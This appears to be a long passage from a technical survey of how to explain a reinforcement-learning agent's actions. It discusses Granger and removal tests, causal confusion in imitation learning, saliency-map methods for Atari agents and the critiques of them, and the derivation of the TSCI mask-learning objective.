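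For each link, the method estimates one strength that all environments share, plus exceptions for individual environments, and a penalty keeps the exceptions few. Zhang and colleagues prove for linear systems that the method correctly identifies the exceptions if an intervention changed the link in at least one environment but in fewer than half, and if the change was large enough that the penalty does not remove it. They also assume that interventions only alter existing links and that the hidden influence is equally strong in every environment. In an experiment with five environments, the true shared strength was 0.5, and the intervention reduced it to 0.05 in the altered environments. The method estimated the shared strength at 0.49 with one altered environment and 0.36 with two, but at 0.07 with three, because the altered environments were then the majority.

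In a simulated chemical plant with a hidden common cause, the method scored 81 for ranking true links above false ones, compared with 62 for an ordinary Granger test, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. The plant's malfunctions served as substitutes for interventions. But the method still scored 79 with data from normal operation alone, so much of its advantage seems to come from modelling hidden influences rather than from the interventions.

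For a simulated agent, a more direct solution is to choose the lamp's side at random in each walk. The lamp then carries no information about the cue, so any remaining link between lamp and turn must come from the lamp's own influence. Zhang and colleagues' approach is more useful for recordings that nobody can repeat, such as logs from robots at several sites where conditions happened to differ.

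### Testing the policy itself

In a Granger test, each of the two predictors learns to make the best use of the information it has. A removal test reruns the agent's own fixed policy, which cannot adapt to the missing observation.

Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, connect the two ideas. They score each input of a trained model by how much the model's error grows without it:

Δεᵢ = (error without input i) − (error with all inputs)

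This resembles Granger's comparison, and Schwab and Karlen argue that it has a causal meaning because his two assumptions hold by construction. The inputs always come before the output, and if the hardware and software are deterministic, only the inputs can influence the output. A programmer can list all the inputs of a function, whereas an economist can never be sure of having recorded every relevant variable.

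The argument is sound if we have listed all of the function's inputs. The analyst also chooses which input to change, so no outside influence can cause both the change and the new output. In this respect a removal test is stronger than any Granger test, because it intervenes on the policy's input. However, Schwab and Karlen's score measures error against the correct answer, and an agent's action seldom has one. An input that switches the agent between two equally bad moves would score zero. To explain an agent's behaviour, we should compare the new output with the agent's original output.

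An analyst can easily leave out an input if the agent has a recurrent state. At the junction, M receives the same frame whether the cue was left or right. An analyst who treats this frame as the only input will see M turn left in some walks and right in others for no visible reason. Adding the recurrent state completes the list of inputs, but then the explanation for the turn is a set of numbers inside the network. To trace the turn back to the cue, the analyst has to feed M the entire walk, starting from the state M had at the beginning. Replaying only the last five frames from an empty state does not work, because M would have no record of the cue and the analyst could not use its turn to explain the original walk.

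Chance also affects an agent's action, because many policies produce probabilities and then draw an action at random. If a policy gives 0.9 to "up" and 0.1 to "down", two runs with the same observations will produce different actions 18 percent of the time. If an analyst changes one frame and the action changes, the random draw may be the only reason. It is better to compare the probabilities or use the same random numbers in both runs.

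Even with a complete list, the argument covers only the path from the policy's inputs to its output. To find an effect that passes through the world, like that of W's cue, we need a new walk, which requires a simulator or a robot that we can send back to the start. We also need either the same chance events in both walks or enough walks to average them out.

Redundant inputs can also mislead removal tests. Suppose R's network can use whichever cue is available. If we blank out either cue, R uses the other, so each seems unnecessary. Only removing both reveals that R needs one of them. Unlike a Granger test, a removal test can still distinguish this network from one that uses only the first cue. But we usually don't know which observations to remove together. A walk of 1,000 steps has 499,500 pairs of observations, and removing a pair would not be enough if the agent had a third copy of the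 information.

Schwab and Karlen recommend removing whole regions of an image, since a single pixel rarely matters. They replace these regions with zeros or their average value. The policy's action may then partly reflect the strange new input, which is a separate problem for methods that hide parts of an image.

### Imitators that copy the past

In imitation learning, an agent can end up acting on links that merely predict. The learner trains on recordings of an expert to predict the expert's next action from what came before, which is the same task that a predictor has in a Granger test. The learner then acts on its predictions, so a link that helped predict the expert becomes a rule for the learner's own behaviour.

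Suppose a human driver changes actions in only 5 of every 100 recorded steps. A policy that always repeats the previous action will predict the driver correctly 95 percent of the time. But if this policy controls a stationary car, the car will never move. The driver's previous action predicted the next one without causing it, because both had common causes, such as the traffic light, which usually stays the same from one step to the next.

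*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) calls this problem causal misidentification. Its remedy is to train a policy that can work with many possible sets of causes, then test it in the environment to find the right set. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of variables. The paper found evidence of the problem in natural imitation tasks but tested the remedy only in simpler artificial ones. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) explains that researchers made these simpler tasks by adding a misleading variable to what the learner sees.

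The 2020 paper focuses on one misleading variable, the expert's previous action, and calls the resulting failure the copycat problem. Even without a record of that action, a learner can often copy it from several recent frames, because they show how the car has been moving. Giving the learner more history can therefore make it drive worse, although the history contains information that a good driver would use. Because the misleading variable is known in advance, the paper's method can work from recordings alone.

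Tests on recorded data tend to miss this error because it appears only when the learner acts. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) write that confused imitators make few errors on recordings but perform poorly once their own actions determine what they see next. The paper's method intervenes on the system's starting state and uses the results to decide which variables to hide from the learner. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides a variable that really influences the expert. They demonstrated it on two small control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a simple robot arm to a target.

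Researchers disagree about how much of the failure comes from mistaken causes. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that one earlier work attributed it to covariate shift rather than causal confusion. Under covariate shift, the learner performs badly because its actions lead it into situations that the expert's recordings don't cover. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a copied action also leads to unfamiliar situations. Asking the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches helps with both problems but takes a lot of the expert's time.

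The 2026 paper describes the problem as unsolved under either name. It lists recent robot policies that link actions to the camera's position and ignore their instructions. In one case it analyses, part of the network can produce exactly the correct training output by copying one of its inputs, so more data would not remove the shortcut.

Changing the previous action in the copycat imitator's input changes its next action, so the previous action is a real cause of what the copycat does, even though it was not a reason for what the human driver did. A removal test on the copycat therefore gives a correct result about the copycat but a false impression of the driver. The same mistake can happen when an analyst trains a simple model to mimic a complicated agent and then explains the simple model. Schwab and Karlen warn that such models need not match the original's behaviour, and the copycat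 shows that even a close match on recordings does not guarantee that the explanation applies to the original.

### Warnings from neuroscience

Neuroscientists have long used Granger tests to study how signals travel between parts of the brain, but they disagree about what the results mean. Patrick Stokes and Patrick Purdon published a critical study in 2017, and two groups wrote separate replies: Lionel Barnett, Adam Barrett and Anil Seth, and Luca Faes and colleagues.

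Part of the dispute was about computation. Stokes and Purdon had shown that separately fitting the regressions with and without the possible cause can make the estimates biased or very noisy. Both replies pointed out that analysts can avoid this by fitting one model and calculating the errors for both regressions from it. *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al.* (Stokes and Purdon, 2017) agreed, but added that many analysts still use separate fits and probably do not know about the problem.

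The disagreement about what Granger causality means was harder to settle. Barnett, Barrett and Seth argued that it measures a "directed information flow" rather than a physical mechanism. Stokes and Purdon accepted the distinction but doubted that researchers would maintain it in practice, because those who find a flow of information will want to explain it in terms of mechanisms. They also objected that the measure leaves out the receiver's internal dynamics.

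A small example shows why that omission matters. Suppose a car's steering angle y depends on its previous value and on a signal x:

yₜ = a·yₜ₋₁ + xₜ₋₁ + noise

Let x and the noise be random, unrelated from step to step, and each have variance 1. The prediction error has variance 2 without x and variance 1 with it, so Granger's measure is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for any value of a between 0 and 1. But a determines how long the signal's influence lasts. After ten more steps, about 35 percent of the initial effect remains if a = 0.9, and practically none remains if a = 0.1. Granger's measure correctly shows how much x helps with the next prediction, but explaining why the car is still turning also requires knowing a.

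Such methods are hard to check on brains because nobody knows the full correct answer. For *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording instead simulated the 6502, a processor with 3,510 transistors that engineers understand completely, while it ran the Atari games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They combined the activity of nearby transistors into regional signals, similar to those that electrodes record in a brain, and ran Granger tests between five regions. Some of the links they found matched real connections, such as the influence of the instruction-decoding circuits on other parts of the chip, but the links alone would not have told them how the processor works.

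They also disabled one transistor at a time. Some transistors were necessary for only one of the three games. This was a causal result, since the game failed without the transistor. But each of these transistors does a small, general job, such as helping to add two numbers, so it would be a mistake to call one of them the Donkey Kong transistor.

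## What does single-step saliency show, and what does it leave out?

A saliency map shows how much each part of a network's input affects one of its outputs. For an agent, that output usually belongs to a single step, such as the probability of moving the paddle up now. Some methods change part of the image and rerun the policy, in effect repeating a removal test across the frame. Others calculate the effect of a very small change.

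### Gradients

The gradient measures how fast an output changes when we change a pixel slightly. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it to examine an agent that computes two quantities separately. One is the value V(s), where s is the agent's input, a stack of frames. The other is the advantage A(s, a), which is how much better or worse than V(s) things will go if the agent takes action a now. Their two maps are

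|∂V(s) / ∂s|  and  |∂A(s, a*) / ∂s|

where a* is the action with the largest advantage. In the racing game Enduro, the value map highlighted the horizon, where new cars appear, and the displayed score. The advantage map was almost empty on an open road, where steering hardly matters, and lit up when a car was directly ahead.

A gradient can fail to predict the effect of a larger change. Suppose a driving agent brakes whenever the brightness of a red light is above 0.5, and the light is now at 0.9. Dimming it to 0.89 doesn't affect the braking, so the gradient is zero, even though switching the light off would stop the agent from braking.

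*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) shows how a gradient map can miss a real effect. The paper rebuilds the Atari console in software so that gradients can be calculated through it. In Space Invaders the joystick moves the player's cannon, but the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number, so the ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is exactly zero. A map based on that gradient would wrongly indicate that the joystick has no effect on the screen. When the gradient calculation used a smooth position instead, the entire gradient fell on the cannon. This experiment explains the console and not an agent's policy, but it has the rare advantage that the correct map is known.

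### Blurring

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make a larger change to a small area. They blur the current frame around one point and see how the policy's output responds. The altered frame is

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + B ⊙ M

where I is the original frame, B is a blurred copy of it, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. M is a mask that is strongest at the chosen point and fades with distance. The saliency of the point is

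S = ½ ‖u − u′‖²

Here u and u′ are the policy's logits before and after the blur. Logits are the raw scores that the network converts into action probabilities, and ‖u − u′‖² is the sum of their squared differences. The researchers calculate S at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurs for an 80-by-80 frame. They produce a second map with a similar formula that uses the value instead of the logits.

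For example, suppose one pixel of the ball in Pong has brightness 1 in the original frame and 0.1 in the blurred copy. If the mask is 1 at its centre, a blur centred on this pixel reduces its brightness to 0.1. Five pixels from the centre, the mask is 0.61, so a blur centred that far away reduces the pixel's brightness to 1 × 0.39 + 0.1 × 0.61 ≈ 0.45.

Suppose the logits for "up" and "down" are 2.0 and 0.0, which gives "up" a probability of 88 percent. Blurring the ball changes the logits to 1.0 and 0.4, which lowers that probability to 65 percent. The ball's saliency is ½(1.0² + 0.4²) = 0.58. If blurring the displayed score lowers the "up" logit to 1.9 and leaves the other unchanged, the score's saliency is ½(0.1²) = 0.005.

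Now suppose blurring a corner of the screen raises both logits by 1, to 3.0 and 1.0. The corner's saliency is ½(1² + 1²) = 1, higher than the ball's. Yet the action probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, so "up" still has a probability of 88 percent. A bright area on such a map doesn't always mean the agent would act differently if that area were blurred.

Greydanus and colleagues tested their saliency maps on a dependence they had planted. They trained agents to imitate a strong player and added a few "hint pixels" at the top of each frame that revealed the player's most probable action. Control agents saw random hints. Both groups matched or beat human baselines, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play, but the maps showed a clear difference in all three games. The maps also helped 31 students judge which of two Breakout agents was more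 robust. The share who chose the control agent rose from 35.5 to 58.1 percent. This is good evidence that blurring can find one strong dependence in a known place. Most dependences researchers want to explain are less obvious, and nobody knows the right answer in advance.

### Objects and chosen actions

People find it easier to think about ghosts and pellets than about pixels. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, therefore search the image for known objects and paint over one at a time with the background colour. An object's saliency is

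w = Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)

where s′ is the input without the object, and Q(s, a) is the long-run reward that the agent expects if it takes action a now. A positive w means that the agent expects less reward without the object, as with a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man. A negative w means that it expects more, as with a dangerous ghost. The squared difference in the blurring method loses this sign.

In one test, 40 people watched a clip of Ms. Pac-Man and judged whether a set of object maps came from that clip. They were right 61 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

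Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, object that both blurring and object masking often highlight things that have little to do with the chosen action. Removing a queen in chess, for example, makes almost every move worse, so the queen gets a high score even when it has no part in the move we want to explain. Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), first converts the Q-values into relative preferences. For the chosen action â,

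P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

and Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â) is how much of this preference disappears with the feature. If every Q-value falls by the same amount, Δp is zero.

The method then checks whether removing the feature also rearranges the preferences among the other actions. It measures this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as they differ, and combines the two results:

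K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

S is therefore low if the feature barely affects the chosen action, or if it strongly rearranges the alternatives.

Suppose Pac-Man goes left, with Q-values of 2 for left and 0 for both right and up. Removing a pellet on the left lowers the value of going left to 0. The preference for left falls from 0.79 to 0.33, the alternatives stay equal, and S is 0.62. Suppose instead that there is a ghost on the right, and removing it raises the value of going right to 3. The preference for left falls further, to 0.26, but K falls from 1 to 0.67 because the alternatives are no longer equal. S is therefore 0.59, when it would have been 0.69 if K had stayed at 1.

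This reduction is hard to justify. Without the ghost the agent would have gone right, so "because of the ghost" is a good explanation of why it went left. SARFA is better at finding what makes the chosen move attractive than at finding what would have changed the agent's choice.

Puri and colleagues gave 40 chess players 15 puzzles, some with saliency maps that explained the move chosen by Stockfish, a strong chess program. Players solved 72 percent of the puzzles with SARFA maps and 57 percent without any map. They solved 41 percent with maps based on Greydanus and colleagues' scoring formula and 25 percent with maps based on Iyer and colleagues' formula, so a map can make players do worse than they would without one. The experiment measured whether a map helps a person find a good move, but did not check which pieces Stockfish's choice depended on. For a strong program, those pieces probably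 overlap a good deal with the ones that help a person find the move.

### Inputs the game would never produce

A network that learns to play Pong is trained only on frames from the game, so training does nothing to make its output sensible on other images. When a blur changes the output, the cause may be the loss of the ball's exact position or the unfamiliar grey smudge left by the blur, and the saliency score does not separate these effects.

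Greydanus and colleagues chose blurring partly to reduce this problem. A plain grey square removes information but also adds new edges and a new colour, and they note that the square might make an image classifier more confident that the picture shows an elephant. A blur adds less, but a blurred ball never appears in Pong either. Whether object masking produces a normal-looking frame depends on the object. The maze may still look normal with one ghost missing, but not without Pac-Man.

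Researchers studying image classifiers have the same difficulty. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, describes how replacing pixels with a fixed value distorted tests of saliency maps, which led to replacements that look more like normal data. It also describes a benchmark that deletes the highest-scoring pixels and then retrains the network, so that images with missing parts are no longer unfamiliar to it. Several saliency methods did about as well on this benchmark as random rankings.

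However, retraining turns a removal test into something close to a Granger test. The retrained network can learn to get the missing information from elsewhere in the image, so its accuracy shows whether the deleted pixels were replaceable rather than whether the original network used them. For agents, there is often a simpler solution than retraining. In the corridor, we can replace the cue for left with the cue for right, which the agent has seen just as often.

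### From maps to explanations

A saliency map is a set of scores that someone has to interpret. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers interpret saliency maps of agents. Starting from 90 papers, they found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that used these maps as evidence, drawn from 11 of the papers. In all 46, researchers took bright areas to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of what the agent was doing. Only 3 of the claims had further experimental support.

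Such a check can be simple. In one of the three experiments, saliency maps of a Ms. Pac-Man agent suggested that it had memorised its route, so the researchers added an extra pellet beside the route. The agent went past without eating it. Other claims would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

An Atari game keeps a game state, which includes the position of every object, and draws each frame from it. Atrey and colleagues classify changes to an image by how they affect that state. A blur is a distortion because it alters the pixels but not the game state. Mirroring the whole scene in Breakout alters both, but the ball, the bricks and any gap between them keep the same relation to each other, so they call it a semantics-preserving change. Moving the agent's character to a new place may alter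 several relevant things at once, which makes the result hard to interpret.

Explanations are usually about objects, so the researchers argue for testing them by changing the game state and letting the game draw the new frame. They did this with Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher set the state directly. They compared gradient, blur and object saliency maps for agents with no recurrent state.

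The researchers first tested a well-known claim that agents playing Breakout learn to aim at tunnels. Agents often dig a tunnel through the bricks, then send the ball through it to bounce around behind the wall, and saliency is high on the tunnel. If the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, saliency should stay high when the tunnel is somewhere else. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, saliency on the tunnel became weaker on the left and stronger on the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The agent's response depends on where the tunnel is, so a general rule about tunnels doesn't explain it.

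The next test used Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Perhaps the agent used the score to keep its place on a memorised route. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps.
- They held it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

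These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, but saliency on the score stayed close to its usual pattern. For object maps, the four correlations between change in reward and change in saliency were weak, ranging from 0.041 to 0.274. The main text describes all but one as insignificant, although the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency is not enough to determine behaviour, since very different behaviour can come with nearly the same map.

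This result partly supports the maps, which indicated that the score mattered, because changing the score did affect the agent. Saliency also need not change whenever behaviour does. Suppose one logit is 0.01 times the displayed score. Its gradient is 0.01 at every score, but raising the score from 100 to 200 adds 1 to the logit and may change the action. The maps could not show how the agent used the score. The experiment, too, relies on unfamiliar inputs, because a score that counts down from 3,000 never occurs in normal play.

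The last test concerned Amidar's enemies, which seemed more salient when close to the player. In 1,000 recorded frames, object maps showed no consistent relation between an enemy's distance and its saliency. Blur maps showed a weak one, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies, so closer enemies were somewhat more salient. But when the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations for blur maps ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, and those for object maps were even closer to zero. As with the lamp in the corridor, the recordings showed a link that the intervention did not, so something else that changes when enemies approach may have produced it.

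### The reply from the TSCI researchers

Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them. Shi and colleagues call this advice contentious. They write that the test does not work for recurrent agents and that it rewards agreement with human judgement, though a map is meant to find the regions the model relies on.

The objection about recurrent agents is only partly right. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions would work badly on these agents, because an agent with memory may carry the effects of one change into the next. Their warning doesn't rule out making a single change and then starting fresh. Even if the test were useless for recurrent agents, its results for agents without memory would still hold.

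The stronger objection is that "tunnel" is a human concept, and a network may respond to a gap in the bricks on one side only. A saliency map that is bright on that side and dim on the other would then describe the network accurately. The Breakout test refutes the claim that the agent aims at tunnels, but it doesn't show that the map was wrong about which pixels the network responds to.

However, most of the 46 claims in the survey were of the kind that the test refutes. Researchers had looked at bright pixels and written about aiming, tracking and preparing. The two groups' positions are therefore compatible, because a map may correctly show which pixels affect the output while the explanation built on it is false. Shi and colleagues' objection is also weak against the score experiment, which measured how much reward the agent earned and didn't require the agent to share any human concept.

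### Newer tests on agents

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, followed their saliency analysis with the kind of behavioural tests the critics had asked for. Their saliency method traces an output back through the network's layers and divides it among the input pixels. They added up the pixel scores for each object and averaged the totals over 50 inputs.

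In Breakout, about 60 percent of the saliency fell on the bricks for agents trained with the DQN or QR-DQN algorithm. For agents trained with A2C or PPO it was about 20 percent, although they earned similar scores to the QR-DQN agents. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents. Three other saliency methods also showed the DQN and QR-DQN agents' heavy reliance on bricks.

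In another experiment, agents played a version of Pong with two balls. When they could reach only one ball, they mostly went for the one with the higher saliency, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this.

These results show that saliency can reveal a weakness that isn't visible in an agent's score. They are more convincing than the usual inspection of a few frames because they compare many agents and include a control. But an average over 50 inputs describes an agent's general tendencies and doesn't explain any one action. Beylier and colleagues also say that their profiles alone cannot establish that a policy uses a feature, and that adding up scores by object may obscure relations such as distance and velocity. Losing velocity would be a serious omission when studying how the past affects an agent's actions, because the agent has to work out velocity from more than one frame.

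### How much of the past a map covers

At the corridor's junction, a saliency map of the current frame misses the cue for both M and W. M stores the cue in its recurrent state, which is not part of the frame. W's map can correctly highlight the lane W is in, but nothing in the frame shows that W is in that lane because of the cue.

If the policy receives a stack of frames, a map can cover all of them. The gradient maps of the dueling-network agent have a score for every pixel in every stacked frame. With four frames, such a map goes back three steps, which is enough to show that the ball's earlier position affects a paddle's movement in Pong. If M received four stacked frames, its map at the junction would cover steps 7 to 10 but not the cue at step 0.

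The agents of Greydanus and colleagues receive one frame per step and have a recurrent layer. The blurring method alters only the newest frame, so information already in the recurrent state can make up for what the blur removes. This may explain why, surprisingly, the map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle as the ball approached their Pong agent, and not even the ball. They concluded that the ball's path was so predictable that the agent hardly needed to look at it, and that the agent had adapted too closely to one opponent. But the agent may have relied heavily on the ball's position in earlier frames. We could test this by blurring the ball in all the recent frames and rerunning the network from the start of the game.

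An analyst can also blur a single old frame in the same way. The network then recomputes its recurrent state, and the change in its present output is the old frame's direct effect. With 256 positions per frame, a history of 100 frames requires 25,600 altered histories for one action. Carrying gradients back through the recurrent state takes less computation. Neither calculation would find the effect of W's cue, because finding it requires a new walk.

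Greydanus and colleagues also tried a preliminary test of memory. They shrank the numbers in the recurrent state by 1 percent and measured how much the policy's output changed. In Pong and Breakout, the change was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. They caution that the policy may be unusually sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Even if memory is most important then, the test doesn't identify which earlier frames the agent was using.

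## How does the TSCI model find the observations behind an agent's actions?

An analyst has to rerun the policy thousands of times to explain one action by blurring every part of every recent frame. The TSCI model instead uses a second network, trained in advance on recordings of the agent, to produce a mask for any new input in a single pass. Its idea of a cause comes from two earlier methods for explaining neural networks, attentive mixtures of experts and CXPlain. Its network comes largely from an earlier project by the same researchers.

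### From Granger's comparison to a trained explainer

Schwab, Miladinovic and Karlen (2018), in *Granger-causal Attentive Mixtures of Experts*, built a network that scores its own inputs. Each input xᵢ goes to a small network of its own, called an expert, which turns it into a contribution cᵢ. Gating networks give each contribution a weight aᵢ between 0 and 1, and the output is the weighted sum

y = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₚcₚ

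The weights look like importance scores, but ordinary training does nothing to make them accurate. It may even give one expert a weight of 1 and all the others 0. Schwab and colleagues therefore train extra predictors alongside the main network. One of them uses the internal features of all the experts, and each of the others has to do without one expert. The importance of an input is the increase in error when its expert is missing, expressed as a share of all the increases:

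Δεᵢ = (error without expert i) − (error with all experts)

ωᵢ = Δεᵢ / (Δε₁ + Δε₂ + … + Δεₚ)

During training, a penalty pulls each weight aᵢ towards the share ωᵢ.

This is close to a true Granger test, because each predictor learns to make the best use of the information it has. But the method only works for a network built with this structure, so it can't explain an agent that already exists.

The model's structure allows information to leak from one input to another, because the gating networks receive the internal features of every expert. Schwab and colleagues argue that such leakage is impossible, since no expert receives another expert's input. But if c₁ were always 1 and c₂ always 0, the output would equal a₁, which could depend entirely on x₂. Expert 1 would then get the credit for information that came from input 2. The penalty discourages this, because leaving out expert 2 would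 raise the error.

CXPlain works with any finished model. Schwab and Karlen measure how much the error increases when each input is removed, then convert these increases into shares with the same formula. Suppose the error is 0.2 with all three inputs, 0.5 without the first, 0.3 without the second and 0.2 without the third. The increases are 0.3, 0.1 and 0, so the shares are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. A separate explanation network then learns to predict these shares from the inputs. Once trained, it can score the inputs of a new example in one pass, even if the correct answer is unknown.

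The second method replaces the first method's Granger test with a removal test, because CXPlain's finished model was never trained to predict without an input. Redundant inputs cause problems for both tests. If a model's only inputs are agent R's two matching cues and either is enough, removing one cue doesn't increase the error. Each cue's share of the total increase is then 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

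Deleting regions one by one also takes a lot of computation when an agent works from images. If we divide an 84-by-84 frame into squares of 6 by 6 pixels, a stack of four frames has 784 squares. CXPlain would have to run the policy once for each square and once for the intact stack, or about 500 million times for the 640,000 stacks that the TSCI model learns from. Shi and colleagues object for a different reason. Things that move, such as cars, do not stay in one square of a fixed grid.

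The alternative came from Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*. Their self-supervised interpretable network, or SSINet, produces a mask for the whole input at once. Training makes the mask as small as possible while keeping the agent's action nearly the same. For an input s, the loss is

½ ‖π(masked s) − π(s)‖² + α · (sum of the mask's weights)

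where π is the policy and α sets the price of showing more of the image. The researchers justified this loss without any appeal to Granger. A year later they reached almost the same loss for the TSCI model, this time starting from a definition of cause modelled on CXPlain's.

### From a definition of cause to a loss

Shi and colleagues treat the agent's input as a set of temporal features. A temporal feature is the series of values that something in the picture, such as a car, takes over the last few frames. By their definition, a set S of these features causes the agent's sequence of actions if the agent can choose better actions with all the features than without S.

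"Better" here means closer to the optimal action, a*. If X is the agent's input and X∖S is the same input without S, the error is d(a*, π(X)) with the full input and d(a*, π(X∖S)) without S. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, d is the Euclidean distance. For discrete actions, it is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability we have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. If all actions count as one unit apart, changing the probabilities of two actions from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3 gives a distance of 0.2.

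The error can also include a small multiple of the difference in estimated value. The agents in the paper have a second network, the critic, that estimates the value function, or how well the agent is likely to do. If the error includes this estimate, a feature that changes it may count as a cause even if it has no influence on the action. The displayed score in Enduro could be such a feature, since it was bright on the dueling-network agent's value map but not on its advantage map.

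The next step adds up the differences in error over an episode. Leaving out the optional value term, this gives

Δε(S) = Σₜ γᵗ [ d(a*ₜ, π(Xₜ∖S)) − d(a*ₜ, π(Xₜ)) ]

where γ is a discount factor that makes later steps count for less. If the sum is positive, S contains at least one cause. The aim is to find a set C in which every feature, and every combination of features, has a positive sum. Hiding all the remaining features, which we can call N, should not increase the error, so Δε(N) should be zero or less.

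These two requirements can conflict. Suppose both of agent R's cues are in the same stack of frames and its policy can use either one. Hiding a single cue changes nothing, so neither cue can belong to C. Both must then belong to N, but hiding both raises the error.

A more practical obstacle is that nobody knows the optimal action in most games, so we cannot calculate Δε at all. Shi and colleagues get around this with the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct way. The distance from a* to the masked action cannot be more than the distance from a* to the original action plus the distance from there to the masked action:

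d(a*, π(X∖N)) ≤ d(a*, π(X)) + d(π(X), π(X∖N))

Subtracting d(a*, π(X)) from both sides gives

d(a*, π(X∖N)) − d(a*, π(X)) ≤ d(π(X), π(X∖N))

The left side is the increase in error we wanted to know, and the right side is the distance between two policy outputs, which we can measure without knowing a*. The Euclidean and Wasserstein distances both obey the rule. The Kullback–Leibler divergence does not, so the derivation fails if we use it to compare action probabilities.

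Adding up the right-hand side over the episode gives an upper limit on Δε(N):

Δε̂(N) = Σₜ γᵗ d(π(Xₜ∖N), π(Xₜ))

Distances are never negative, so this limit can't fall below zero. If it is zero, Δε(N) can't be positive, so hiding N does no harm. The TSCI model therefore looks for features that we can hide without changing any of the agent's actions.

### What the derivation changes

Suppose the optimal steering angle is 1.0 and the agent steers at 0.6. When we hide a billboard beside the road, the agent steers at 0.9. Hiding the billboard reduces the error from 0.4 to 0.1, so Δε is −0.3 and the billboard is not a cause by the first definition. But the action changed by 0.3, so the upper limit is 0.3. The mask must leave the billboard visible to keep the steering at 0.6, so the billboard is a cause by the final objective.

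The final objective gives the better explanation. The billboard distracts this agent, so an explanation of its bad steering should include the billboard. The first definition would also miss a feature whose removal moved the steering from 0.6 to 1.4, because both angles are 0.4 away from the optimum. It can also miss a feature that helps at one step and does equal harm at another, since the two differences cancel in the sum. The final objective uses distances between the original and masked actions, which cannot cancel. The change also suits the researchers' aim from 2020, when Shi and colleagues wrote that a bad action still counts as interpretable if we can faithfully explain the reasons for it.

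But the result is a removal test on a fixed policy, with the usual strengths and weaknesses of such tests, rather than Granger's test. Granger's test compares two predictions of something that neither predictor determines, whereas the policy with its full input produces the agent's action and so predicts it perfectly. We could have reached the final objective more directly by replacing a* with π(X) in the original definition. The error with all features visible would then be zero, and Δε would become Δε̂ without the triangle inequality.

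The derivation also switches from finding features the agent needs to finding a set of features that is sufficient. The definition tests whether the actions get worse when the candidate features are hidden, while the final objective tests whether the actions stay the same when everything except the candidates is hidden. For agent R, either cue is enough, so the smallest mask contains one cue and hides the other. This resolves the conflict in the definition, but a reader of the mask might wrongly conclude that R could not use the hidden cue.

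In *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), who include three of the four TSCI researchers, object to matching actions at all. They argue that an agent learns to earn reward, and that a car that moves left by 0.12 avoids a collision just as well as one that moves left by 0.15. A mask that has to reproduce 0.12 exactly may include details that don't affect the agent's success.

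Yang and colleagues tested this in Duckietown, a driving simulator, with masks trained in the same way as SSINet's. The masks highlighted the white lines on both sides of the lane and the yellow line in the middle. When they removed the yellow line, the agent earned about as much reward as before. They then trained a new agent on roads without a yellow line, and its masks still highlighted the yellow line. They conclude that action matching produces irrelevant explanations, because an agent trained without the line does not use it.

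That conclusion goes too far. A network can respond to something it never saw in training, and reward is too coarse to show slight changes in steering. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the line affects the exact action. Masked and unmasked agents acted less alike on roads without the yellow line, and more alike when the researchers added two extra yellow lines. The line may therefore affect the exact steering angle without affecting how well the agent drives.

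Their alternative is a mask that keeps the agent's reward the same. In Pong, where the reward is 0 on most steps whatever the agent does, matching only the next reward would hardly constrain the mask. A longer version compares the rewards over several steps. The agent takes one action based on the masked input, and the game then continues with the agent seeing the full input. Unlike the TSCI objective, this version includes the action's effects on the environment, but it measures how those effects change rewards, not later actions.

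### The mask and its price

The derivation treats features as items that we can put in one set or another, but nobody has made a list of the features in a video frame. The TSCI model instead learns a function g that gives every pixel in the stack a weight between 0 and 1. The masked input is

f(X) = X ⊙ g(X)

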